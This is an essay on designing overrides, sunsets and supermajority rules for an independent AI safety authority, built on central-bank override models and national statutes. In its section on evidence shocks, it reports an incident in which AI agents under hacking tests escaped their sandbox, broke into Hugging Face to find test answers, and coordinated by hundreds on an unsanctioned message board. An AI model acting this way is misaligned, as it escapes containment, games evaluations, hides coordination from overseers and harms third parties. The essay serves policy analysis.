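# Escape clauses, overrides, sunsets and supermajorities in delegated AI safety regimes

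## What it means to delegate AI safety decisions and keep a way out

Governments often delegate decisions to bodies that work without daily instruction from ministers. Central banks set interest rates, for example, and medicines regulators decide which drugs may go on sale. A government could likewise delegate decisions about the safety of advanced AI to an independent body, such as an agency, a board or a supervised private organisation. Whoever drafts the law must then decide when and how elected politicians can undo the body's decisions, and what they must give up to do so. Lawyers and economists have several devices for this, including overrides, waivers, expiry dates, supermajority votes and exit clauses in treaties, each of which gives up some commitment in return for some flexibility.

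An invented case will help compare escape clauses, overrides, sunsets and supermajorities. A country's legislature has set up an AI safety authority, whose nine-member board must approve any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) before a company may release it. In March a company submits a new model. The authority's testers find that it can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help, and the board blocks the release. The company says it has since added safeguards that prevent this. It employs several thousand people, a foreign rival has just launched a similar product, and an election is seven months away. The government wants the model released.

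Ministers might be right, since the new safeguards may work or the test may have been a bad one. But ministers might also be thinking mainly about the election. It is hard to tell from the outside, because either way they would say that circumstances have changed. Much of the difficulty in designing a way out comes from this.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

The usual explanation for why a government creates a body that can refuse it is temptation. The government may later have a short-term reason to relax or tighten a rule, one it would want to resist if it were deciding in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but its author will want to drop it when the time comes to act, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

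The standard example is monetary policy. A government promises low inflation, and the unions and firms that believe it agree on modest wage rises for the coming year. Once they have signed, the government gains by breaking its promise, because cutting interest rates raises output and employment for a while, which is especially useful just before an election. Unions and firms expect this, so they write higher inflation into their contracts, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can make its promise believable by delegating to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than ministers do and whom they cannot easily instruct. But such a banker will react too little to a very large shock, so economists have modelled a central bank that the government can overrule, but only at a cost to itself.

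In the invented case, ministers drafting the statute would have had no particular model in mind and would have wanted the authority to hold back anything dangerous. In March, facing a named company, its workforce and a rival's launch, they would want an exception. Someone who expects governments to feel little pressure of this kind has little reason to want an independent body.

### Two ways to get it wrong

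An AI safety authority that nobody could overrule would be safe from political pressure, but the country would be stuck with its mistakes. A system of delegation therefore has to guard against two errors. The government may abandon a sound rule under pressure, for example by letting a dangerous model go on sale because an election is close. Or the country may keep a rule that new evidence has made wrong. A model might stay blocked even though its safeguards work, because nobody has the power or the nerve to lift the block.

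Making the board harder to overrule lowers the risk of abandoning a sound rule but raises the risk of keeping an outdated one. This trade-off becomes less severe only if someone can check whether the evidence has changed. Many laws therefore add a trigger, which is a fact or finding that someone must establish before anyone may depart from the rule.

Outdated rules are common in technology law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US attempt to regulate home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Expert bodies do not reliably prevent this problem. Winter and Bullock also cite the International Energy Agency, which spent over a decade forecasting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

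Winter and Bullock also argue that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate later. But the difficulty of changing rules is at least as good a reason for a legislature to write an exit into the law at the start, while doing so is still easy. They acknowledge that waiting is also risky, because building a competent regulator takes years and an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly once the danger is plain.

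An outdated rule can also be too lenient. If the authority in the hypothetical case keeps testing for last year's dangers, it will approve models that it should block.

### How fast the evidence moves

How much weight to give the risk of outdated rules depends on how often evidence shocks occur. An evidence shock is new information that changes which rule is right. Two events in 2026 give some idea of their frequency.

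One is a jump in a test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

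The scoring exaggerates small differences. For each level a model finishes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical human needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. Testers stop a model at about five times the human count, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4% or more. An average of 0.50% therefore means Opus 4.6 finished very little beyond the easy opening levels.

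The two figures are also roughly comparable. In March every model received the same short prompt and no tools, and its own reply carried over to the next turn. September's 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness (a harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can reach and what it remembers). This harness also gives every model the same minimal interface, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own memory management features, so that score is not comparable with March's 0.50%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness, so most of the increase came between that model and Astra.

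Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing humans from AI. By September, Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though with the more generous harness. These results don't show that Astra is dangerous. The games are closed-ended and deterministic, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. But if a safety board had based a decision in March on models being unable to learn unfamiliar tasks, it would have had to reopen that decision within six months.

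The other event bears directly on the danger of AI. In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with their usual refusals reduced, in a test environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside that environment and used it to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and called the incident unprecedented.

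Reports of the incident kept changing for weeks. Early accounts described an attack on Hugging Face by one or two agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). At the end of August, the research institute METR put the number at roughly 700 over six days and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's own longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the incident a "warning shot" and traced the first unauthorised messages to May. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much it mattered.

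Suppose the authority in the invented case had to rule on a comparable model that summer. On 1 July it would have known of no such intrusion. By 22 July it would have known of a break-in, apparently by an agent or two, and by 27 August it would have known of a break-in by several hundred agents working together. If the rules had allowed only one decision, with no review, the outcome would have depended on the date of the hearing.

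### The devices

An escape clause is a provision that permits departure from a commitment under stated conditions. Overrides and waivers are both escape clauses. In an override, a government or legislature formally replaces the independent body's decision with its own. A waiver lets one case depart from a rule that otherwise stays in force.

Other devices depend on dates or vote thresholds. Under a sunset clause, a rule or power ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause is milder because it only requires somebody to reassess the rule by a set date, and the rule stays in force meanwhile. A supermajority requirement sets the threshold for a change above a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes. The reversion point is whatever applies if nobody makes a decision, for instance after a sunset date has passed.

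| Device | What it would do in the invented case | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The government replaces the board's refusal with its own decision that the model may go on sale | The government |
| Waiver | This model gets permission, perhaps for certain customers only; every other model still needs the board's approval | Whoever the statute empowers to grant it |
| Sunset clause | The board's power to block models ends after, say, three years | Those who want to keep the power, by renewing it |
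| Review clause | The board must look at its refusal again within, say, 90 days; the model stays off sale until it decides otherwise | The board |
| Supermajority requirement | The legislature can lift the block only with two thirds of the votes, so a government with a narrow majority needs the opposition | Two thirds of the legislators |
| Reversion point | If the sunset date passes without a vote, the model may go on sale, unless the statute names some other default | Nobody |

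An override requires action from those who want change, while a sunset clause requires it from those who want to keep things as they are. In a legislature where passing anything is hard, this difference, shown in the last column, can decide the outcome by itself.

The effect of a supermajority requirement also depends on the reversion point, which is the outcome that applies when the board falls short of the required majority. Suppose a board of nine needs a two-thirds majority to act, and five members want to block a model while four want to approve it. If the statute lets models go on sale unless six members vote to block them, the model goes on sale. If the statute keeps models off the market until six members approve them, the model stays off the market.

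The main thing to settle about an override is the override cost, which is what politicians lose by using it, whether through lost votes, a damaged reputation, market reaction or procedural demands. In the invented case, the statute might require the minister to publish reasons and defend them before the legislature. If criminals later used the model in an attack, everyone would know the minister had let it through. The hope is that these consequences would deter a minister who only wanted to win an election, but not one who had good evidence.

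### Loosening and tightening

In the invented case, the government would use the override to loosen restrictions, by allowing a model the board rejected. It could also use the override to tighten them. For example, the board might approve the model and something like the July intrusion might happen a month later. The government might then want to stop sales while the board stands by its approval.

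In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the order (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). The administration also asked OpenAI that month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Neither step was an override in the sense used here, since neither replaced an independent body's decision, and OpenAI received only a request. A formal US power to block unsafe models was still a proposal in late October, when CNA reported that senators had debated one in September but not moved it forward.

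Governments may also be tempted to block products without good safety reasons. After a frightening incident, a government may want to be seen doing something, whether or not the evidence supports a ban. A minister who loses nothing by blocking a product can also threaten a company that has annoyed him.

A legislature could make it easier to block a model than to release one, for example by letting ministers block a model quickly but requiring them to win a vote before they release one. A mistaken block can end the day after someone spots the mistake, whereas a company that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies. However, delaying a release may also reduce safety. A government that blocks a model with strong hacking skills keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would have used it to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. After the July intrusion, for example,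 OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security staff special access to its models so that they could strengthen their defences.

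## How a costly override disciplines both sides

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) introduced the model of a central bank that the government can overrule only at a cost. The cost affects both sides. The government accepts decisions it mildly dislikes, and the banker gives ground when the government objects strongly.

### A strict banker

Lohmann built on Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which proposed an inflation-averse central banker. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), who see central bank independence as under threat, still start from that proposal.

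A little algebra shows what such a banker gets right and wrong. Suppose the government dislikes inflation and also dislikes output below its target. Let π stand for inflation, and let S stand for how far output would fall short of the target if inflation were zero. S is the sum of:

- k, the permanent gap between what the economy normally produces and what the government would like it to produce
- u, this year's shock, which is positive when the news is bad
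- πᵉ, the inflation that unions and firms expected when they agreed on wages (if prices then fail to rise, wages are too high and firms hire less)

Each point of inflation closes one point of the shortfall. In simplified notation, the government's loss is

(S − π)² + aπ²

where a is the weight it puts on inflation. Squaring means that small misses hardly matter while large ones matter a great deal. The loss is smallest when π = S/(1 + a), so that is what a government in charge of monetary policy would choose. Unions and firms can do the same calculation, and average inflation settles at k/a.

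The strict banker puts a heavier weight on inflation, a + e, and so chooses π = S/(1 + a + e). Average inflation falls to k/(a + e). If a and e are both 1, average inflation is half what the government would have produced, but the banker offsets only a third of any shock, whereas the government would have offset half. This makes little difference in a mild year, but after a big shock it means a lot of unemployment that society would have accepted some inflation to avoid. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on stable inflation. Because that weight is the same every year, the banker is a bit too lax in quiet years and too rigid in crises.

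### Adding the override

Lohmann let the government treat quiet years and crises differently. In her model the two sides move in this order:

1. The government picks a banker and fixes the override cost, c.
2. Unions and firms agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect.
3. The shock arrives, and both the government and the banker see it.
4. The banker sets inflation.
5. The government either accepts this or pays c, dismisses the banker and sets inflation itself.

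The government moves last, and it will override only if the banker's choice raises its loss by more than c. With the loss function above, that extra loss is (1 + a) times the squared gap between the inflation the banker sets and the inflation the government wants. The government therefore tolerates any gap up to √(c/(1 + a)). The banker anticipates this and will not want to go past that limit, because an override would set inflation at the government's preferred level, while stopping at the limit keeps it lower.

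For example, if a and e again equal 1 and c equals 2, the government tolerates a gap of one point.

| | Mild year (S = 3) | Crisis (S = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation the government wants | 1.5 | 6 |
| Inflation the banker wants | 1 | 4 |
| Government's extra loss if the banker does as it likes | 0.5 | 8 |
| Inflation the banker sets | 1 | 5 |

In the mild year, an override would add 2 to the government's losses and save it only 0.5, so the government does nothing and the banker sets policy as it prefers. In the crisis, an override would save the government 8, so it would be willing to use one. The banker therefore raises inflation from 4 to 5, which reduces the government's extra loss to exactly 2, and the government no longer gains by overriding.

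So for small shocks the bank behaves as if it were fully independent, and for large ones it concedes just enough to keep the government from stepping in. In equilibrium, meaning when each side responds as well as it can to the other and everyone's expectations turn out right, the government never uses the override. An unused override power may therefore still have a large effect, so counting overrides is a poor way to measure political influence over an independent body.

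A bad shock also doesn't have to be as large as a good one to move the banker from independence to concession, because S already includes k and πᵉ.

### Why the best cost lies in between

If c is zero, the banker has to give the government exactly what it wants every year, so delegation achieves nothing. If c is infinite, the government never overrides the banker, and the strict banker does too little in a crisis.

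Raising the override cost c slightly above zero lets the banker hold inflation slightly below what the government wants every year. Each small gap does very little harm, because the loss depends on the square of the gap, but wage setters now expect lower inflation all the time. Lowering c from a very high level changes policy only in the largest shocks, when the banker's stubbornness does the most damage. Wage setters will expect slightly more inflation once they know the banker gives way in emergencies, but emergencies are rare.

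Mihov and Sibert (2002) summarise Lohmann's result in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding the banker, the arrangement works better than either an independent banker who shares society's preferences or a stricter banker whom nobody can overrule.

### When the authorities really do suspend the rule

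*Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard 1988, published in a journal the following year) attached a cost to departing from a monetary rule before Lohmann did. In its model, a central bank follows a simple rule in normal times and incurs a fixed cost whenever it departs from that rule. If society sets the cost "large enough but not too large", the bank abandons the rule only after a big shock.

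In this model, the bank sees the shock, compares the damage from keeping the rule with the cost of breaking it, and either follows the rule in full or drops it and uses its own judgement. There is no second player to make a last-minute concession, so in some years the bank does drop the rule, and policy jumps.

The jumps can be worth it. With equal weights on inflation and output, a standing gap of k = 1, and shocks spread evenly between −2.67 and +2.67, Flood and Isard's formulas imply that the best policy is to follow the rule in half of all years. The expected loss is about 2.7, compared with about 3.4 for never departing from the rule and 3.2 for having no rule. (These figures leave out the cost of breaking the rule, which Flood and Isard treat as falling on the central bank rather than on society.) Average inflation in the years when the rule is suspended is also lower, at 0.67 compared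 with 1 under pure discretion, because wage setters asked for less knowing there was an even chance that the rule would hold. But a rigid rule does better if shocks are small or the standing temptation is large.

Flood and Isard had in mind events too rare or strange for a rule to cover in advance, including wars, market panics and "horizon-expanding inventions". The last phrase fairly describes an AI model that suddenly does something nobody tested for. The AI counterpart of their central bank would be a safety board that publishes a threshold but may set it aside if it is willing to face hard questions in the legislature. A strict central banker suits Lohmann's model because someone else can override the banker, whereas Flood and Isard want central bankers whose preferences are close to the public's because those bankers must also decide when to break the rule.

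### When people expect the escape

The theory so far assumes that the public forms sensible expectations about when the government will use the exit. Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) showed that more than one set of expectations may be sensible. The paper is about the European Monetary System, in which countries fixed their exchange rates against each other but could change them under stress, presumably with some political damage to the government.

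Suppose wage setters think a devaluation is unlikely. They ask for modest pay rises, unemployment stays moderate, and only a severe shock makes devaluing worth the political cost. If they instead think a devaluation is quite likely, they ask for larger rises to protect themselves. Wages are then too high for the existing exchange rate, unemployment goes up, and a fairly ordinary shock is enough to make the government devalue. Both beliefs prove correct, even though the political cost of devaluing is the same in each case.

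Obstfeld worked through four numerical examples. He scored each outcome by the proportional increase in the economy's shocks that would make a government with perfect commitment do equally badly. Zero is therefore the best possible score, and a score of 2 means the shocks would have to be three times as large. The scale changes with the government's preferences, so the figures in the table can be compared only within a row.

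| Standing temptation | Willingness to give way | Escape clause works as planned | No escape at all | Other outcomes with the same override cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.414 | None |
| Small | 0.9 | 1.365 | 2.162 | 1.504 |
| Large | 0.9 | 1.902 | 2.162 | 2.653 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 2.402 and 3.291 |

The second column is the share of a shortfall that the policymaker would offset if free to act. In the top row there is only one outcome, and the escape clause is a clear improvement. In the third row the clause could reduce the loss from 2.162 to 1.902, but the same clause at the same cost could also raise it to 2.653. The chance of devaluation in a given period is 13.5% in the good outcome and 44.6% in the bad one. The bottom row is worse still, and it is a realistic case. Obstfeld estimates that a policymaker willing to bear three years of 2% extra unemployment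 to lower inflation permanently by one point would still have a willingness to give way of about 0.74.

Obstfeld says it may be better to make devaluation prohibitively costly if the bad outcome is a serious risk. He notes that a country can suffer the bad outcome without devaluing, because the high wages and unemployment occur anyway. A 1996 version of *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses* adds that a switch between outcomes may look like a sudden speculative attack.

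Something similar could happen in the invented AI case, although wages play no part in it. A company that expects the government to overrule the safety authority may sign up customers and hire staff before the board has ruled, and spend less on the safeguards that would have satisfied the testers. By March a refusal would eliminate far more jobs than it would have the previous autumn, so the government overrules the authority, as the company expected. Under the same statute and override cost, the company would have spent the winter on safeguards if it had expected a refusal to stand. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be for AI companies, but it is a good reason not to judge an override clause by its wording alone.

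### A worked example

A simpler calculation, again with made-up numbers, shows how the best override cost depends on how often evidence shocks occur. Suppose an AI safety board decides how many months a company must test a model before releasing it, and the board normally wants six. The government overrides the board if the squared gap between the board's decision and the number of months the government wants is greater than the override cost, c. The board knows this, so it never lets the gap exceed T = √c.

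In most cases, with probability 1 − p, six months of testing is right and the government is tempted to ask for b = 2 months fewer. The board gives way until the gap between them is T months, which leaves its decision b − T months from the right answer. With probability p, there has been an evidence shock in which new safeguards have made most of the testing pointless, and one month would do. The government is right this time, but the board still thinks six, which is five months too long. The board again gives way until the gap is T, so its decision ends up T months from the right answer.

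If the harm from a mistake is its size squared, the expected loss for any T up to b is

(1 − p)(b − T)² + pT²

A larger T reduces the first part and increases the second. The two effects balance at T = b(1 − p). Raising T above b has no benefit, because at T = b the board can already ignore the temptation completely, and a higher T would only make it more stubborn about its own errors.

| Chance of an evidence shock | Best override cost | Loss at that cost | Loss with a free override | Loss with no override |
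|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |

When evidence shocks are rare, the best override cost is fairly high. The board then orders 5.8 months of testing when the government is merely tempted, and comes down from six months to 2.8 after an evidence shock. When shocks occur half the time, the best cost is much lower, and the board orders five months when the government is merely tempted and two after a shock. Removing the override is better than making it free when the probability of a shock, p, is 0.1, but far worse when p is 0.5.

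Research on central banks has produced similar findings. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, found that optimal central bank independence rises when governments gain more from surprise inflation and falls when productivity shocks vary more. They tested these and related predictions on 19 industrial countries.

The formula for the best T does not include the size of the evidence shock, five months, because once a government can overrule the board at a moderate cost, the board's error is limited to T however far it started from the truth. Without an override, the size matters a lot. A legislature that is unsure how wrong a board might be therefore has a stronger case for some kind of override than one that is unsure only how often the board will be wrong.

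It could also misjudge how often shocks occur. If it set c at 3.24 because it expected rare shocks, but they turned out to be common, the loss would be 1.64 instead of the best possible 1. If it set c at 1 and shocks turned out to be rare, the loss would be 1 instead of 0.36. Either loss is still lower than with no override or a free one, although 1.64 is only modestly better than the 2 that a free override would give.

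### If the board reads the evidence better

All of this assumes that the government is right after an evidence shock. That is a reasonable simplification for monetary policy, since the government in Lohmann's model shares society's preferences and everyone sees the same shock. It is doubtful for AI, because the board employs the testers and ministers may be relying on what the company tells them.

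Suppose an evidence shock works the other way, with testers discovering a danger that calls for 11 months of testing while ministers, who do not understand the finding, still want six. The board is then right both when the government is tempted and when the evidence changes, so every concession makes things worse. The best override cost is high enough that the board never has to concede, here at least 25. A free override produces a loss of 6.1 when shocks are rare and 14.5 when they are common. The moderate cost of c = 1, which looked ideal for frequent shocks, still produces a loss of 8.5.

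That reverses the lesson of the table. If the government is the better judge of new evidence, frequent shocks are a reason to make the override easy to use. If the board is the better judge, they are a reason to make it very hard to use. If each side is right after half of the shocks, the best override cost is 6.25 whether shocks are rare or common, which is higher than either figure in the table. So rapid AI progress is not, by itself, an argument for giving politicians an easy way to overrule a safety body.

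Which side would read the evidence better probably depends on the kind of evidence. A board with its own testers should know more about what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Intelligence agencies may know more about who is already using a similar model in an attack. A single override cost therefore cannot fit both kinds of evidence well.

### Strong temptation can look like strong evidence

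The override cost limits overrides to cases where the government wants its way badly enough, but it does not reveal why the government wants it. The worked example has a good outcome because the temptation (two months) is much smaller than the error after an evidence shock (five months).

If the government is tempted to cut five months, the filter hardly works. With rare shocks, the best possible loss is 2.25, only slightly better than the 2.5 without an override. A government in a close election, or one convinced that a foreign rival is about to overtake it, might want a release as badly as a government with excellent evidence. No value of c can separate the two, which is the main weakness of relying on cost alone. Separating them would require something else, such as an outside check on the evidence.

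The board must also be able to compromise. The board in the example can offer 5.8 months, but a board that can only say yes or no cannot. With c at 3.24, a government tempted by two months then faces a squared gap of 4, which exceeds the cost, so it overrides. The carefully chosen cost performs as badly as a free override. Any cost between 4 and 25 would work perfectly with this yes-or-no board, since the board would hold out against temptation and give in completely after an evidence shock. A legislature therefore needs to know whether the board can grant partial approvals, such as a release to a few customers, before it decides how hard to make the override.

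### Does anyone know the cost?

The board has to know the override cost, c, to concede just enough. Suppose the true cost is 3.24 but the board believes it is 4. The board then thinks it can stay up to two months from the government's wish without being overridden, so it concedes nothing when the government is tempted. At the true cost, overriding is worthwhile, so the government overrides and gets the full two months. It also overrides after every evidence shock. The loss rises from 0.36 to 3.6, and the government incurs the override cost every time. If the board instead believes the cost is 2.25, the loss is only 0.45. A board that is unsure of its political protection therefore has good reason to concede more than it needs to.

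Legislators cannot set c, the cost of an override, by statute alone. They can require published reasons or a parliamentary vote, but most of the cost comes from how other people react. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, calls these audience costs. A government that dismisses a central banker gets front-page coverage and may lose votes, and investors may move their money abroad. On this account, an institution gets its strength from an audience that notices when politicians interfere with it and can punish them.

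Voters can impose the heaviest penalty for an override, but Lohmann argues that they can tell only a few situations apart, so they may punish a justified override as harshly as a cynical one. Specialists who follow an institution closely can excuse an override made for a good reason, but there are far fewer of them. An AI safety authority that only specialists have heard of would therefore have a weak defence against ministers. But if the public knows the authority well, ministers might leave a bad decision in place because the penalty for overruling it would be too heavy.

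The cost of an override may also depend on its direction. Obstfeld gives his policymaker one cost for raising the currency's value and another for lowering it. A month after a frightening AI incident, a minister who overruled the board to ban a model might suffer no political damage and even gain votes, while one who overruled it to release the same model could lose office, even if both faced the same procedural hurdles.

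*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that policymakers are reluctant to commit strongly because a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty if broken. The politicians who write an override clause may likewise be reluctant to set high hurdles, since they may expect to be in office when someone wants to use it.

### What counts as an emergency

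In Lohmann's model both sides see the same shock, so the banker can calculate the government's reaction exactly. Real laws have to describe the emergency in words, and Mihov and Sibert doubt that this can be done precisely. Their example is British law, which lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances". People are unlikely to agree on what that phrase covers, so a government that wants to meddle can claim that such circumstances have arrived. Models in which the two sides have different information address this problem directly.

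Mihov and Sibert also object that her result requires a lot of credibility from a government that lacks it by assumption. The public must believe that the government would step in during a crisis and hold back otherwise. They propose a committee with overlapping terms and no override. New members who would like more inflation act tough while shocks are small, because a tough reputation is useful to them later. They stop pretending when a shock is large enough. The members' own incentives thus produce independence in quiet times and flexibility in a crisis. Such a committee could suit an AI safety authority if its members could recognise an evidence shock, since nobody outside could correct them.

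### One decision after another

These models of the override treat each decision separately. Flood and Isard say they leave reputation out, as does Obstfeld. In practice, a government that overruled a safety board would probably find the next override harder if it turned out to be wrong and easier if it got away with it. A decision about AI can also change what is left to decide, as when a company publishes a model for download.

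Small concessions can add up over repeated disputes, even if the government never overrides the board. In the example with c at 3.24, a tempted government gets a concession of 0.2 months, and in the model the board starts again from six months next time. If the next round started from 5.8 months instead, and the government again wanted two months less, the board would give up another 0.2. After ten such rounds it would be down to four months, which is all the government originally asked for.

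## Override clauses in practice: central banks and Canada's Charter

In Lohmann's model, the override cost is a single number. People who draft statutes have to create that cost through procedure, by specifying who signs the order, what the government must publish and how long the decision lasts. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain all have such procedures in their central bank laws, and their governments appear never to have used them. Canadian legislatures can also override certain constitutional rights. Legislatures outside Quebec rarely used this power for decades, but provinces have invoked it about a dozen times since 2018.

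### What makes an override costly

Australia's clause is the most detailed about publicity. Section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 deals with disagreements between the government and the central bank's board. The text in AustLII's *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy* sets out these steps:

1. The Treasurer (Australia's finance minister) and the board try to agree.
2. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement on the dispute.
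3. The Treasurer may then recommend a policy to the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice and can impose it on the bank by order.
4. The Treasurer tells the board what the policy is and that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. The board carries out the policy for as long as the order requires.
6. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer puts three documents before each House of Parliament: the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement.

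The duty to publish was in the original Act (Parliament of Australia, 1959). William Spooner, who spoke for the Treasurer in the Senate in 1959, said a government should overrule the bank only when the disagreement was "brought out before the Parliament so that all may see the effect of it". The source for the quotation is the Australian Citizens Party, a minor party that later criticised the case for repealing the clause.

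If the order is in writing, ministers can't later deny giving it. Because the government has accepted responsibility, it can't blame the bank if inflation follows. The board's statement probably matters most, because it gives opposition politicians and journalists an expert case against the government. The board writes it before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, so nobody can dismiss it as hindsight.

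Australia's clause sets no time limit. A limit makes the government face the embarrassment again if it wants to continue the override, and it ends overrides whose reason no longer applies.

None of this matters much unless someone can punish the government. Investors can do so within minutes when it pressures a central bank, but an AI safety board would have no such protection. In the invented case, if the minister overruled the board and released the model, the company's shares would probably rise, which would leave more of the punishment to voters, legislators and the press.

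Publishing the board's statement would also be harder. A central bank can publicly explain its interest rate without helping anyone do harm, but a report on how a model breaks into computer networks may contain details that attackers could use. A minister could cite this danger to justify publishing nothing. The statute could address this by having the board itself write a public version.

### Four clauses compared

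| | Australia | New Zealand | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Reserve Bank Act 1959, section 11 | Reserve Bank Act 1989, section 12; now the 2021 Act, section 125 | Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 |
| What the government can replace | The bank's policy | The bank's economic objective | The bank's monetary policy, in specific terms | The bank's monetary policy |
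| Trigger | A failed attempt to agree | No emergency test | A disagreement that survives consultation | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" |
| Form | Order by the Governor-General on ministers' advice | Order by the Governor-General on ministers' advice | Written directive from the finance minister, with cabinet approval | Treasury order |
| Publication | Parliament, within 15 sitting days | Published order | Official gazette at once; Parliament within 15 days | Parliament, after the Treasury makes the order |
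| Bank's own statement | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Time limit | None | 12 months under the 1989 Act, renewable | Whatever period the directive specifies | 28 days unless both Houses approve; three months at most |
| Known uses | None | None | None | None |

Britain has the tightest limits. The Treasury can act at once, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses vote to keep it. A government with a secure majority would win those votes, though it would have to defend itself in public first. The three-month limit on an order works for interest rates because the bank can raise them again afterward. It would help little with AI if the order let a company publish a model for download, because people would still have copies after the order expired.

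New Zealand's clause differs in that the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* lets ministers replace the bank's objective by order, but the bank's monetary policy committee still decides how to pursue it. The Act also restricts ministers' separate powers to give the bank directions. They must consult the bank, sign the direction, publish it and present it to Parliament, and they must review it within five years if it has no expiry date. With a few exceptions, they may not use these powers to require a particular result for a particular person.

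That last restriction would suit an AI safety authority, because a decision on a model concerns one company, which may have friends or enemies in government, whereas an interest rate applies to a whole country. A legislature could let ministers change the authority's general standard, such as how much risk it accepts in return for defensive uses, but not let them order the release of a particular model. Ministers who wanted to help one company would then have to loosen the rule for its competitors as well. However, a mistake about one model would be harder to correct.

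New Zealand also shows the limits of a carefully drafted clause. In December 2023 its Parliament changed the bank's objective by ordinary legislation, dropping an employment goal and leaving price stability. The newly elected government had a majority in Parliament's single chamber, so it did not need a temporary order. Politicians will normally take the easiest route to what they want, so making an override harder to use achieves little if passing an ordinary Act is easier.

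Canada adopted its clause after a dispute that it had no procedure for resolving. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government thought that James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was keeping monetary policy too tight. Ministers asked him to resign. When he refused, they got a bill through the House of Commons declaring his post vacant. The Senate gave him a hearing and rejected the bill, and he then resigned.

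His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the public understanding that the government could direct the bank if it did so openly, and that a governor who could not accept the directive should resign. Parliament wrote the directive power into law in 1967. The threat of resignation gives the government a reason for restraint that the statute does not, since a respected governor's resignation warns the public in a way that even inattentive voters may notice.

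### Australia nearly repeals its clause

In 2023 an independent review of Australia's central bank recommended repealing section 11. The government introduced a bill that November, and a Senate committee heard witnesses the following February. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records their evidence.

Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, gave four reasons for repealing section 11. No government had ever used the power, and similar countries had no such power. Repeal would fit with other changes that made the bank more transparent and accountable. Section 11 also gave ministers the power to overrule the bank, which he thought should belong to Parliament. He said it was unhealthy to keep setting up a confrontation between ministers and the bank, and stressed that Parliament could still overrule the bank by legislation.

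The comparison with other countries was weak. Treasury official Luke Yeaman told the committee that the executive had no override in Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States or the European Union. He may have meant that New Zealand's ministers cannot set the interest rate. They can, however, change the objective that determines it. He also left out Canada and Britain, whose governments have an override and whose institutions closely resemble Australia's.

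Some opponents of repeal had worked under the clause. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, called it a "politically demanding process" that governments would use only in the most extreme circumstances. He expected that if a crisis came after repeal, Parliament would pass "hastily put together legislation". Peter Costello, a former Treasurer, thought the central question was whether Parliament should keep its sovereignty over the bank.

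The economist Steven Hamilton cited a dispute from the 1930s, when the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more and the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money. The government had no recourse. Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that an elected government should prevail in a serious dispute because it answers to the public. His colleague Richard Denniss thought repealing the override might make the bank less independent, because ministers without an open procedure would pressure board members in private.

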